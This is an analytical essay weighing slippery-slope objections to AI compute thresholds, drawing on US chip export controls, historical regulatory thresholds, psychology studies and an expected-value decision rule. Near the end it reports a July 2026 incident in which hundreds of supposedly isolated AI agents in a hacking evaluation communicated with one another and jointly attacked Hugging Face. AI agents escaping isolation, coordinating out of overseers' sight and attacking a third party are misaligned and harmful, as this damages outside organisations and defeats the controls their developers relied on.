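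The 2023 rule also covered more countries and weaker chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries under the wider licensing requirement, though BIS would normally approve sales to many of them. The same article describes a "gray zone" of chips that fell below the density limit but seemed to defeat the rule's purpose. Sellers had to notify BIS about these chips, and BIS could restrict them later. A third round in December 2024 dealt mainly with chipmaking equipment and added more than 140 organisations to a restricted list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

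Officials' reason for the limits had no obvious stopping point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022) quotes him as saying that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The older aim would have required officials to raise the limit whenever chips improved, but under the new one they could always justify another restriction. This is the danger Rizzo and Whitman see in a vague theory.

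### The relaxation of 2025 and 2026

Each round of chip export controls through January 2025 was wider than the last, and the Diffusion Rule extended licensing to nearly the whole world. That pattern fits a slippery slope, but it did not continue under the next administration, which did not share Sullivan's aim. That administration dropped the Diffusion Rule and announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

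Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials began considering each licence application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it. The change applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, if their memory was also below a set speed. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Sellers still needed a licence, so the limit had not moved, but crossing it had less serious consequences.

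Alexander had mentioned some of the conditions, such as identity checks and testing by an outside laboratory. The exporter also had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, and that shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to American customers. It had to list any remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and several other places, or owned by companies from those places. The next day, the president imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips (Mondaq, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

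Officials need little information from a seller whose application they mean to refuse, but they need a great deal to grant permission with conditions. The relaxation therefore gave BIS more to inspect than the near-ban it replaced, so people whose main fear is surveillance of computing can't assume that a looser rule will bring less of it.

The looser rule also did not quickly lead to sales. According to licensing records, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

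The older limits also stayed in force after BIS retreated from the newest one, the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its 2023 license requirement for advanced chips still applied to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever they operated. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance cleared up a doubt that the retreat had created. Chip policy in mid-2026 was looser than in January 2025 but much stricter than before October 2022.

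### From selling chips to renting them

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. BIS once advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such services, but Congress did not pass the bill.

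In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to advanced AI chips anyway. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or the other listed countries. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts whether the statute supports every part of it. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, which National Law Review expects to surprise many companies.

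This is a very strong example for those who object to agency power. Officials said that an activity lay outside their rules, failed to get a new law, and then regulated it by extending the old one. The same could happen to an AI law that lets an agency decide what counts as a covered model, though it is much less likely where a statute fixes both the threshold and the duties.

The new limit equals about 758 H100 chips. At half their top speed, they would take about 31 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and ten months to reach 10^25, so the rule is aimed at serious AI developers, not hobbyists. It applies to exports, so it does not cover data centres inside the United States. But it requires exporters to get information about who owns the companies that rent the chips from their customers. If a data centre does not provide enough of this information, the exporter is presumed to have known of a forbidden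 use.

Whether the November rule was stricter than the Diffusion Rule depends on the measure. The Diffusion Rule allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit, so WilmerHale expects more companies to trigger the new one. But the old allowance applied to chips shipped to a customer, while the new limit applies to access by companies from particular countries. BIS also replaced worldwide licensing with requirements for named destinations, starting with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

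Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December its leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. Another would restrict chipmaking tools, and the third would require exported chips to have a way to track their location or monitor stocks. Of the measures in this record, the third is closest to the chip registers that Scher and colleagues want, although it would apply only to chips sent abroad. None of the three was law yet, and in 2025 Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the annual defence bill.

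### Older limits

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who opposes the chip bills recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded, he writes, by building satellites without American parts. He is criticizing the rule's effects, but his example also suggests why export limits get looser. Companies that are losing sales have a strong reason to lobby, and they can point to the foreign firms that are gaining them.

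Congress relaxed the satellite rules in the 2010s. The government relaxed limits on fast computers sooner. In 1996 American exporters needed a licence to sell a civilian buyer in China a computer that could perform more than 7 billion theoretical operations per second. By 2002 the government had raised the figure to 190 billion, because ordinary machines kept passing the earlier limits. For much of the 1990s companies could freely export only encryption software with short, weak keys, but in 2000 the government lifted most limits on commercial products.

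In banking law, Congress applied stricter supervision after the financial crisis to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply some of the rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023. Its failure is a reminder that raising a threshold, the change objectors prefer, can also be a mistake.

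Drink-driving limits in the United States have fallen over time. Many states once used a blood-alcohol limit of 0.15 per cent, later adopted 0.10, and then moved to 0.08 after Congress threatened in 2000 to withhold road funds from states that did not. Utah has since lowered its limit to 0.05. Each step came with evidence about crashes, so many people would call this learning rather than a slippery slope. But a driver who had accepted 0.15 on the promise that it would go no lower would still have been misled.

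Volokh's example of a smoking ban also went as objectors would expect. In 1993 the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, wanted to restrict cigarette machines. Its vice chairwoman said there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission's main concern was minors' access to the machines. Seven years later, the same commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. Volokh opens the conclusion of his article with newspaper reports of both events, and he reprinted it on his blog as *Slippery Slope Arguments*.

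| Rule | Number | Duties or scope | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 10^26 FLOP throughout | Reporting | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Diffusion Rule's control on model weights | 10^26 FLOP throughout | Licence to export | Never enforced, and removed in November 2026 |
| California | 10^26 FLOP in both bills | Milder in SB 53 than in the vetoed SB 1047 | In force |
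| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP throughout | More models pass the line each year | In force |
| Chip exports to China | Performance limit kept, density limit added in 2023 | Tightened to January 2025, then relaxed, then extended to renting | In force, with further bills pending |
| Exports of fast computers | Raised repeatedly | Fewer sales needed a licence | Looser than at first |
| Exports of encryption | Most limits on key length lifted | Far fewer products needed approval | Looser than at first |
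| Large banks | Raised from $50 billion to $250 billion | Fewer banks covered | Looser than at first |
| Blood alcohol | Lowered from 0.15 to 0.08 per cent or less | More drivers covered | Stricter than at first |
| Smoking in Princeton | None | From cigarette machines to a ban in restaurants and taverns | The later rule was far stricter |

### Did the earlier rules cause the later ones?

A series of tighter rules is only a slope if the earlier ones helped to bring about the later ones. The best evidence of this comes from the chip limits, where companies found ways around a limit and that led BIS to widen it. Nobody would have built the A800 without the 2022 rule, and BIS would have had no reason to stop considering link speed in 2023 if sellers had not used it to get around that rule. Chinese companies also rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres, partly because they could not buy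 them, and BIS then regulated renting.

This resembles Volokh's account of evasion, but in his marijuana example the strict ban gains the votes of people who had wanted no ban at all. The officials who wrote the 2023 rule already wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, and were fixing the 2022 rule because it had failed to do so. Someone who supported that aim has little reason to call the fix a slippery slope, though someone who supported the 2022 rule only because it was narrow has more reason to object.

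Evasion was only one reason for the 2023 rule. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after the first limits appeared, and Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) links the tightening partly to what such models had shown that AI could do. Officials might have started restricting chips then even if they had never done so before. The push for the chip bills of 2026 also gained strength from a scandal at Nvidia involving Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The scandal would have mattered much less without existing restrictions, so the earlier rules and the new alarm both contributed to the push.

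Chip controls began a year before the first reporting threshold for AI models, so the threshold can't have started them. Even if opponents had defeated every AI reporting rule since 2023, BIS would still have started asking who rents chips in Malaysia.

Early laws on AI models fairly clearly supplied material for later ones. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper who thought the federal draft drew on laws from California, New York and Illinois. The draft uses the same revenue figure as SB 53 to pick out large developers, and defines catastrophic risk in much the same way. Such copying makes new laws easier to write, as Volokh would expect.

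But the states' laws also gave companies a reason to want a federal law that would override them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has campaigned for a single national standard and counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. If it had passed, SB 53 would have helped bring about a stricter federal rule but also helped block stricter state ones, and an objector who counts the first effect must also count the second.

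Public alarm is the obvious common cause. Hendrix reports a survey from early 2026 in which 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 per cent of Republicans. In an exit poll that November, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Most of these people live in states that have no compute threshold, so a threshold in their own state can't have shaped their views. The return of the federal proposals also suggests that demand for regulation doesn't depend on having a threshold in place. Trump removed the reporting threshold in January 2025, and within eighteen months members of both parties were drafting a stronger one.

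Biden's order may still have influenced the drafters, since the FRONTIER Act uses its number. But the objectors' argument needs a stronger kind of influence. Without the order, Congress might have chosen 10^25 or a threshold based on spending, and the desire for audits could have been just as strong.

Comparing places that began with a threshold to places that didn't would test this better, but so far there is little to compare. No American state or European country in either group requires a licence for all AI training, which is the outcome people usually warn about. Researchers could compare smaller steps, such as the audits in Illinois, but they would need to account for states copying one another, because a legislature without a threshold can still learn from California's.

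The Princeton case has the same problem. The restriction on cigarette machines may have made the commission more confident, or the growing evidence about second-hand smoke may have led to both rules. In 2006, New Jersey banned smoking in restaurants and bars across the state, including in towns that had not regulated cigarette machines. That makes it more likely that the evidence led to both rules, but it doesn't prove that the first rule had no effect in Princeton.

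### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Among the older cases, four limits were loosened and two were tightened, but a different choice of cases could easily change that count. The national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which Congress introduced in 1974 and repealed in 1995, would add another loosening. The limit on lead in household paint, which regulators cut from 600 parts per million to 90, and the minimum age for buying tobacco, which Congress raised from 18 to 21, would each add a tightening. Nobody has a complete list of numerical limits from which to take a fair sample, and people tend to remember the ones that changed.

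The apparent direction of change also depends on the dates chosen. Chip export rules tightened in four steps between October 2022 and January 2025, then only loosened from May 2025 to January 2026. Over the full record to December 2026, they moved back and forth and ended stricter than they were at the start.

The cases suggest why some limits rise and others fall. Limits on computers and encryption rose because the technology improved until ordinary products crossed them. Technical progress did not similarly reduce the harm from a given amount of alcohol, and the legal limit for drivers fell as people became less willing to accept that harm. A compute trigger meant for the few leading models is more like the old computer limits, while a cap meant to prevent a fixed danger is more like the limit for drivers. One would expect this pattern from technical progress, but half a dozen cases chosen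 with hindsight can't establish it.

Who bears the burden of a threshold also matters. Export limits on chips restrict foreign buyers, who can't vote in American elections, and a few sellers, who can lobby. The bank threshold applied to domestic companies with allies in Congress, and Congress raised it. AI developers are more like the banks in this respect, which is a reason to expect them to resist stricter thresholds with some success. The comparison is weaker if the public comes to fear AI more than it feared mid-sized banks.

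Some legal thresholds never change, so a list of changes omits them. The US government has required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. That figure stayed the same for half a century, while inflation extended the rule to transactions worth less in real terms.

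## How much weight a wedge objection deserves

A legislator usually has to vote on a threshold before anyone can show whether it will lead to wider controls. A legislator who accepts a wedge objection is therefore acting on an unproven forecast.

### Cornford's joke and the euthanasia debate

The classicist F. M. Cornford mocked this way of arguing in *Microcosmographia Academica*, his 1908 satire on university politics. Under his "Principle of the Wedge", you should not act justly now, because people may then expect you to act even more justly later, and you may lack the courage to do so. He concluded from a companion principle about dangerous precedents that nobody should ever do anything for the first time.

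Fifty years later, the objection was central to a debate about euthanasia. Yale Kamisar, an American law professor, argued in 1958 that a law allowing voluntary euthanasia might open the way to killing people who had not asked to die. Glanville Williams, a British legal scholar who wanted such a law, replied that the wedge objection was "the trump card of the traditionalist", because an opponent can use it against any reform. In a passage quoted in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, he added that traditionalists are most likely to use it when the case for reform is strong, because then they have no other argument.

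Williams may have been right about his opponents' motives, but people also raise wedge objections against bad proposals. In 1785 James Madison opposed a proposal for a small Virginia tax to pay Christian teachers, writing that "it is proper to take alarm at the first experiment on our liberties". Virginia dropped the proposal and passed a law protecting religious freedom the next year. Volokh quotes Madison's line when he asks whether to refuse a tempting first step.

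### Who has to prove what

A wedge objection can be impossible for a bill's sponsor to disprove. The sponsor of a reporting rule can produce evidence about what the reports would contain and cost, but can't prove that no legislature will ever build a licensing system on top of them. If an objector could defeat a bill just by saying that a later legislature might extend it, no bill would pass.

Walton observes that calling the objection a slippery slope can put the objector on the defensive by making them seem to have committed a fallacy. The label became popular quite recently. When he searched Google's book database for "slippery slope fallacy", he found no uses in 1960, a slight increase by 1980 and then a tenfold rise that peaked in the 1990s.

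Neither move shows a legislator how likely the later rule is. It seems fair to ask the objector, who made the forecast, to name the steps that would lead to that rule and the people who would take them. If the bill lets an agency lower the threshold, the sponsor, who wrote it, should explain why.

These arguments seldom change minds. Mayo noticed around 1990 that slippery slope arguments had almost entirely replaced appeals to the sacredness of life in the euthanasia debate, yet usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already agree. One reason may be that, as Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016) found in *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change*, people who hear such an argument infer that the speaker opposes the proposal. A company that would have to pay for compliance may prefer to talk about future threats to home computers, and legislators will often guess why. Even if they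 are right about the company's motive, that doesn't make its forecast false.

### LaFollette's case against using such arguments

In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette accepts that some slippery slope arguments are sound but thinks people should avoid them in moral and political debate. He argues that they mainly serve to protect existing arrangements by making people afraid of change. In 1846 an American preacher opposed freeing slaves because a black man might then become a governor or a judge. Others used similar arguments against votes for women, public education and the forty-hour week.

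LaFollette also argues that a slippery slope argument is unnecessary when it is right. Suppose a counsellor tells an alcoholic not to take one drink at a party. Her evidence is that one drink has repeatedly led this man back to heavy drinking, and she does better to remind him of that than to talk about slopes. Without that history her advice would be too cautious, since most people can have a drink without becoming alcoholics. So people who make slippery slope arguments should present their evidence instead, and they are playing on fear if they have none.

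He also argues that failing to act has consequences and forms habits, just as acting does. A country that refuses nuclear power avoids the risk of a meltdown but may come to depend more on fossil fuels. Similarly, a legislature that rejects a reporting rule may get used to knowing nothing about the largest training runs.

Schauer could accept most of this, since he also required evidence for each slope. Volokh would dispute more of it. LaFollette counts something as a slippery slope only if it proceeds by small, similar steps, so he excludes the worry that a small victory will encourage gun-control campaigners to seek a larger one. He finds that worry plausible but calls it an ordinary generalisation about those campaigners. Volokh includes it because it affects how a voter should decide. A legislator doesn't need to settle which definition is better, because the chance of a licensing law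 is the same under both.

The history also counts less against a first rule than it seems to. The preacher of 1846 correctly predicted that freedom would eventually lead to black governors and judges, but he was wrong to think this was bad. That is a reason to examine an objector's view that the danger case is bad separately from the forecast that it will happen. Later legislators will have seen how the first rule worked, so if they choose a wider one, they may know something that the objector doesn't.

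Refusing a threshold keeps the law the same, but AI models will continue to change. Someone who wants to preserve the status quo might therefore support a threshold, or even a cap, so that next year's world resembles this year's.

In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, Enoch makes a slippery slope argument against using any slippery slope arguments, and his argument needs evidence too. He would have to show that accepting a sound warning about a chip register makes legislators more likely to believe an unsound one, and that this does more harm than ignoring every sound warning. Experiments suggest that people can tell some of these arguments apart, though perhaps not by the right features.

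### What makes people find these arguments convincing

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, asked 60 psychology students to rate four arguments from 0 to 10, on topics including identity cards and voluntary euthanasia. They varied how likely the feared outcome seemed and how bad it was. In the version of the euthanasia argument that made the outcome seem more likely, the British Medical Association warned that doctors would find it hard to write clear guidelines. In the other version, it reported that most hospital patients were unconcerned.

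Students gave higher ratings when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse, which is broadly sensible. But weighing risks properly means multiplying likelihood by severity, so likelihood should matter more when the outcome is terrible, and the ratings did not clearly show this. Corner and colleagues suspected that they had too few participants, and report finding the effect in later work.

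People find a slippery slope argument stronger when its first step resembles the feared outcome. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, attributed this to people's tendency to put similar cases in the same category. In one experiment, people's confidence in how they had sorted the cases predicted how strong they thought the argument was.

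Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, gives the figures for experiments of this kind, including the one about areas of natural beauty. Students read that the Finnish government had refused protected status to regions with 114 and 149 species of large animals and granted it to regions with 224 and 259. They then considered a region with 179 species.

- Some students learned that a region with 194 species also qualified. Of these, 11 out of 15 said that the region with 179 should qualify too.
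- For others the extra region had 218 species, and none of the 15 said so.
- Two further groups rated a housing association's argument that protecting the extra region would lead to protecting the one with 179. The average rating was 4.0 when the extra region had 194 species, and 2.6 when it had 218.

Most students therefore extended their approval to the next region when the difference was 15 species, but none did when it was 39. In a follow-up, 40 students judged the region with 179 species twice, first after hearing about the region with 218 and then after hearing about the one with 194. Many changed their answer from no to yes, and half approved it the second time. If legislators behave the same way, a series of small cuts to a compute threshold is a more realistic fear than one large cut.

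Corner also tested an example without numbers, in which islanders were sorting crimes into those punished by more or less than 20 years in prison. Students rated the argument that leniency for assault with a knife would lead to leniency for assault with a gun at only 5.0 out of 10. The rating fell to 2.7 when the first crime was assault without a weapon.

The participants were small groups of students at one university, judging invented cases. In *And the next thing you know*, Anderson et al. (2025) still found only a few lines of research on the psychology of these arguments. More importantly, most of the experiments measured how convincing an argument seemed, and an argument can seem convincing even when the slide it predicts is unlikely. *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives the example of the prediction that same-sex marriage would lead to marriage between humans and animals. People who thought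 both were unnatural saw a short step between them, while almost everyone else saw a huge one. Similarly, someone who regards all regulation of computing as tyranny will see little distance between requiring a safety report and searching private laptops.

The popularity of a wedge objection is no better guide to how much weight it deserves. PsyPost describes a study in which researchers used ChatGPT to classify more than 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit. Slippery slope reasoning was more common in conservative forums than in liberal ones, and comments that used it tended to get more votes. In forums organised by party, many of those votes probably came from people who already agreed.

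### A rule for deciding

A legislator can compare the threshold's benefit with the extra risk it creates. Let B be the threshold's own benefit minus the cost of complying with it, and let C be the net harm of the danger case. Let p1 be the chance of the danger case if the legislature adopts the threshold, and p0 the chance if it does not.

With the threshold, the expected result is B − p1 × C. Without it, the expected result is −p0 × C. Refusing the threshold is better when the second figure is higher, which is when

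(p1 − p0) × C > B.

Mayo states much the same condition in words. He thinks a slippery slope argument succeeds when the first step significantly raises the chance of something so bad that the step's attractions aren't worth the risk.

Suppose a legislature is considering a duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and opponents fear it will lead to a licence requirement for every run above 10^23 FLOP. All the numbers are invented. Over ten years, the reporting duty would have a net benefit of $200 million, and the licence requirement would have a net harm of $10 billion. The duty is worth having unless it raises the chance of the licence requirement by more than 2 percentage points, because 2 per cent of $10 billion is $200 million. Suppose also that everyone agrees the chance of the licence requirement is 6 per cent if the duty passes.

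| Chance of the licence without the duty (p0) | Risk added by the duty | Expected cost of that risk | Net value of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 points | $500 million | −$300 million |
| 4% | 2 points | $200 million | 0 |
| 5% | 1 point | $100 million | +$100 million |
| 8% | −2 points | −$200 million | +$400 million |

If the duty passes, the chance of the licence is 6 per cent in every row, yet the duty ranges from a clear mistake to an excellent idea. To show that the legislature should refuse a reporting rule, an objector therefore has to prove both that licensing is fairly likely after the rule and that p0, the chance of licensing without it, is much lower. Public debates tend to skip p0 because, if the rule passes, nobody will see what would have happened without it.

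p0 is hard to estimate even after the second law has passed. The Volokh Conspiracy warns that people then easily assume powerful social forces made the second law inevitable, when the first law may have led to it. An objector can fairly raise this point against anyone who says that licensing was coming anyway.

The rule doesn't require proof. If a legislator thinks the reporting duty has an even chance of adding 4 points to the risk and otherwise adds nothing, they should count it as adding 2 points. A legislator who has no idea whether the duty makes licensing more or less likely should put the difference near zero and vote on the duty's merits.

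Very large costs can make the calculation useless. If the danger case is worldwide tyranny and an objector puts its cost at $10 trillion, raising its probability by one in 40,000 would outweigh the $200 million benefit. No one can estimate political risks that precisely. LaFollette points out that any action could conceivably lead to disaster, and that nobody would oppose educating the poor because it could end in a nuclear meltdown. The objector needs evidence that the rule makes the outcome more likely before a huge cost counts for anything. A supporter who counts preventing human extinction among the threshold's benefits needs the same kind of evidence.

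### When refusing a rule leads to a harsher one

The last row of the table, in which the reporting duty makes licensing less likely, represents the opposite slope. Schauer said that the other side can usually construct one. Suppose the legislature refuses a modest rule and a serious accident follows. Frightened legislators have no reports to consult and no experienced officials to advise them, so they pass the strictest bill available.

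The 8 per cent could arise as follows. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious accident within ten years. Without a reporting duty, an accident leads to licensing 40 per cent of the time and nothing else does, so p0 is 8 per cent. With the duty, legislators are better informed, and an accident leads to licensing only 20 per cent of the time, which contributes 4 per cent. But the duty also makes licensing easier to adopt in quiet times, which adds 2 points, so p1 is 6 per cent. In this example, the duty raises the chance of licensing by 2 points through the ordinary slope and lowers it by 4 through the opposite one. If the duty had no effect on what legislators do after an accident, p1 would be about 10 per cent, and the 2 points of added risk would cancel the duty's whole benefit.

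There is some historical evidence that disasters bring strict rules. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the country had had a milder drug law since 1906, and that law did not prevent the stricter one. Most people would now call the stricter law an improvement, which is a further reason to ask whether the danger case is bad.

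The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, is a more recent test. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the company during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI worked out, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible. A duty to report incidents could not have given officials an earlier warning, because OpenAI did not yet know its agents were involved.

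The federal government had no compute threshold at the time, so the opposite slope predicts a harsh response. What followed in Washington was fairly mild:

- In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.
- On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and the attack need not have been its main cause.
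- The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

Members of Congress proposed much stronger measures that summer and autumn, including the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the pause on advanced AI that Sanders and Casar sought. None had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act came from a draft published in June, before the attack, so some legislators already wanted strict rules.

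The incident therefore gives the opposite slope only weak support. It suggests that 40 per cent is too high a chance of licensing after an accident of this size, though an accident that killed many people might have a very different effect. It is also an imperfect test. OpenAI is based in California, where SB 53 already applied, so supporters of thresholds can't use the attack to show what happens without an early rule. Objectors can't cite it as evidence for their slope either, because California has not rushed towards licensing.

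### Repealing the rule or amending it

The first step is less risky if the legislature can notice a slide and reverse it. In the table's first row, the reporting duty adds 5 percentage points to the chance of licensing. If the legislature would reverse 60% of slides before they did much harm, the added risk would fall to 2 points, and the duty's expected benefits would equal its expected harms.

Laws are often harder to repeal than legislators expected. In Volokh's marijuana example, a proposal to legalise the drug again could not win enough votes. Some effects also outlast the law. A government that repeals a register of chip owners may still have the list, while one that repeals a reporting duty is left with some old safety reports, which are fairly harmless.

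Deciding against a threshold can be as hard to undo as adopting one. If a company publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, no later law can recall every copy. The ability to repeal a threshold is a reason to try it only if the threshold would have few lasting effects after repeal, and that reason is stronger if waiting could allow permanent harm.

Often most of the added risk comes from one clause, so the legislature can amend the bill instead of rejecting it. Suppose that the reporting bill in the table's first row lets an agency lower the threshold on its own, and that this power accounts for 4 of the 5 points of added risk. Removing it would make the law slower to adapt and reduce its benefit from $200 million to $170 million. The remaining point of risk costs $100 million. The amended bill would therefore have a net benefit of $70 million, compared with a net loss of $300 million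 for the original.

An amendment is worth making whenever it reduces the expected cost of the danger case by more than it reduces the rule's benefit. Here it saves $400 million of expected cost and gives up $30 million of the rule's benefit. California's legislators made this kind of amendment when they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition in SB 53. Opponents who had asked for that change gained something useful by objecting, even though they didn't defeat the bill.

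Amendment works less well when the benefit and the danger come from the same part of the law. A register of who owns advanced AI chips and where they are kept helps inspectors find secret training runs, but a later government could use it to seize the chips. Deleting the addresses would make the register safer but nearly useless. A legislator then has to compare the bill's whole benefit with the whole added risk, and a well-supported wedge objection can be a good reason to vote no.
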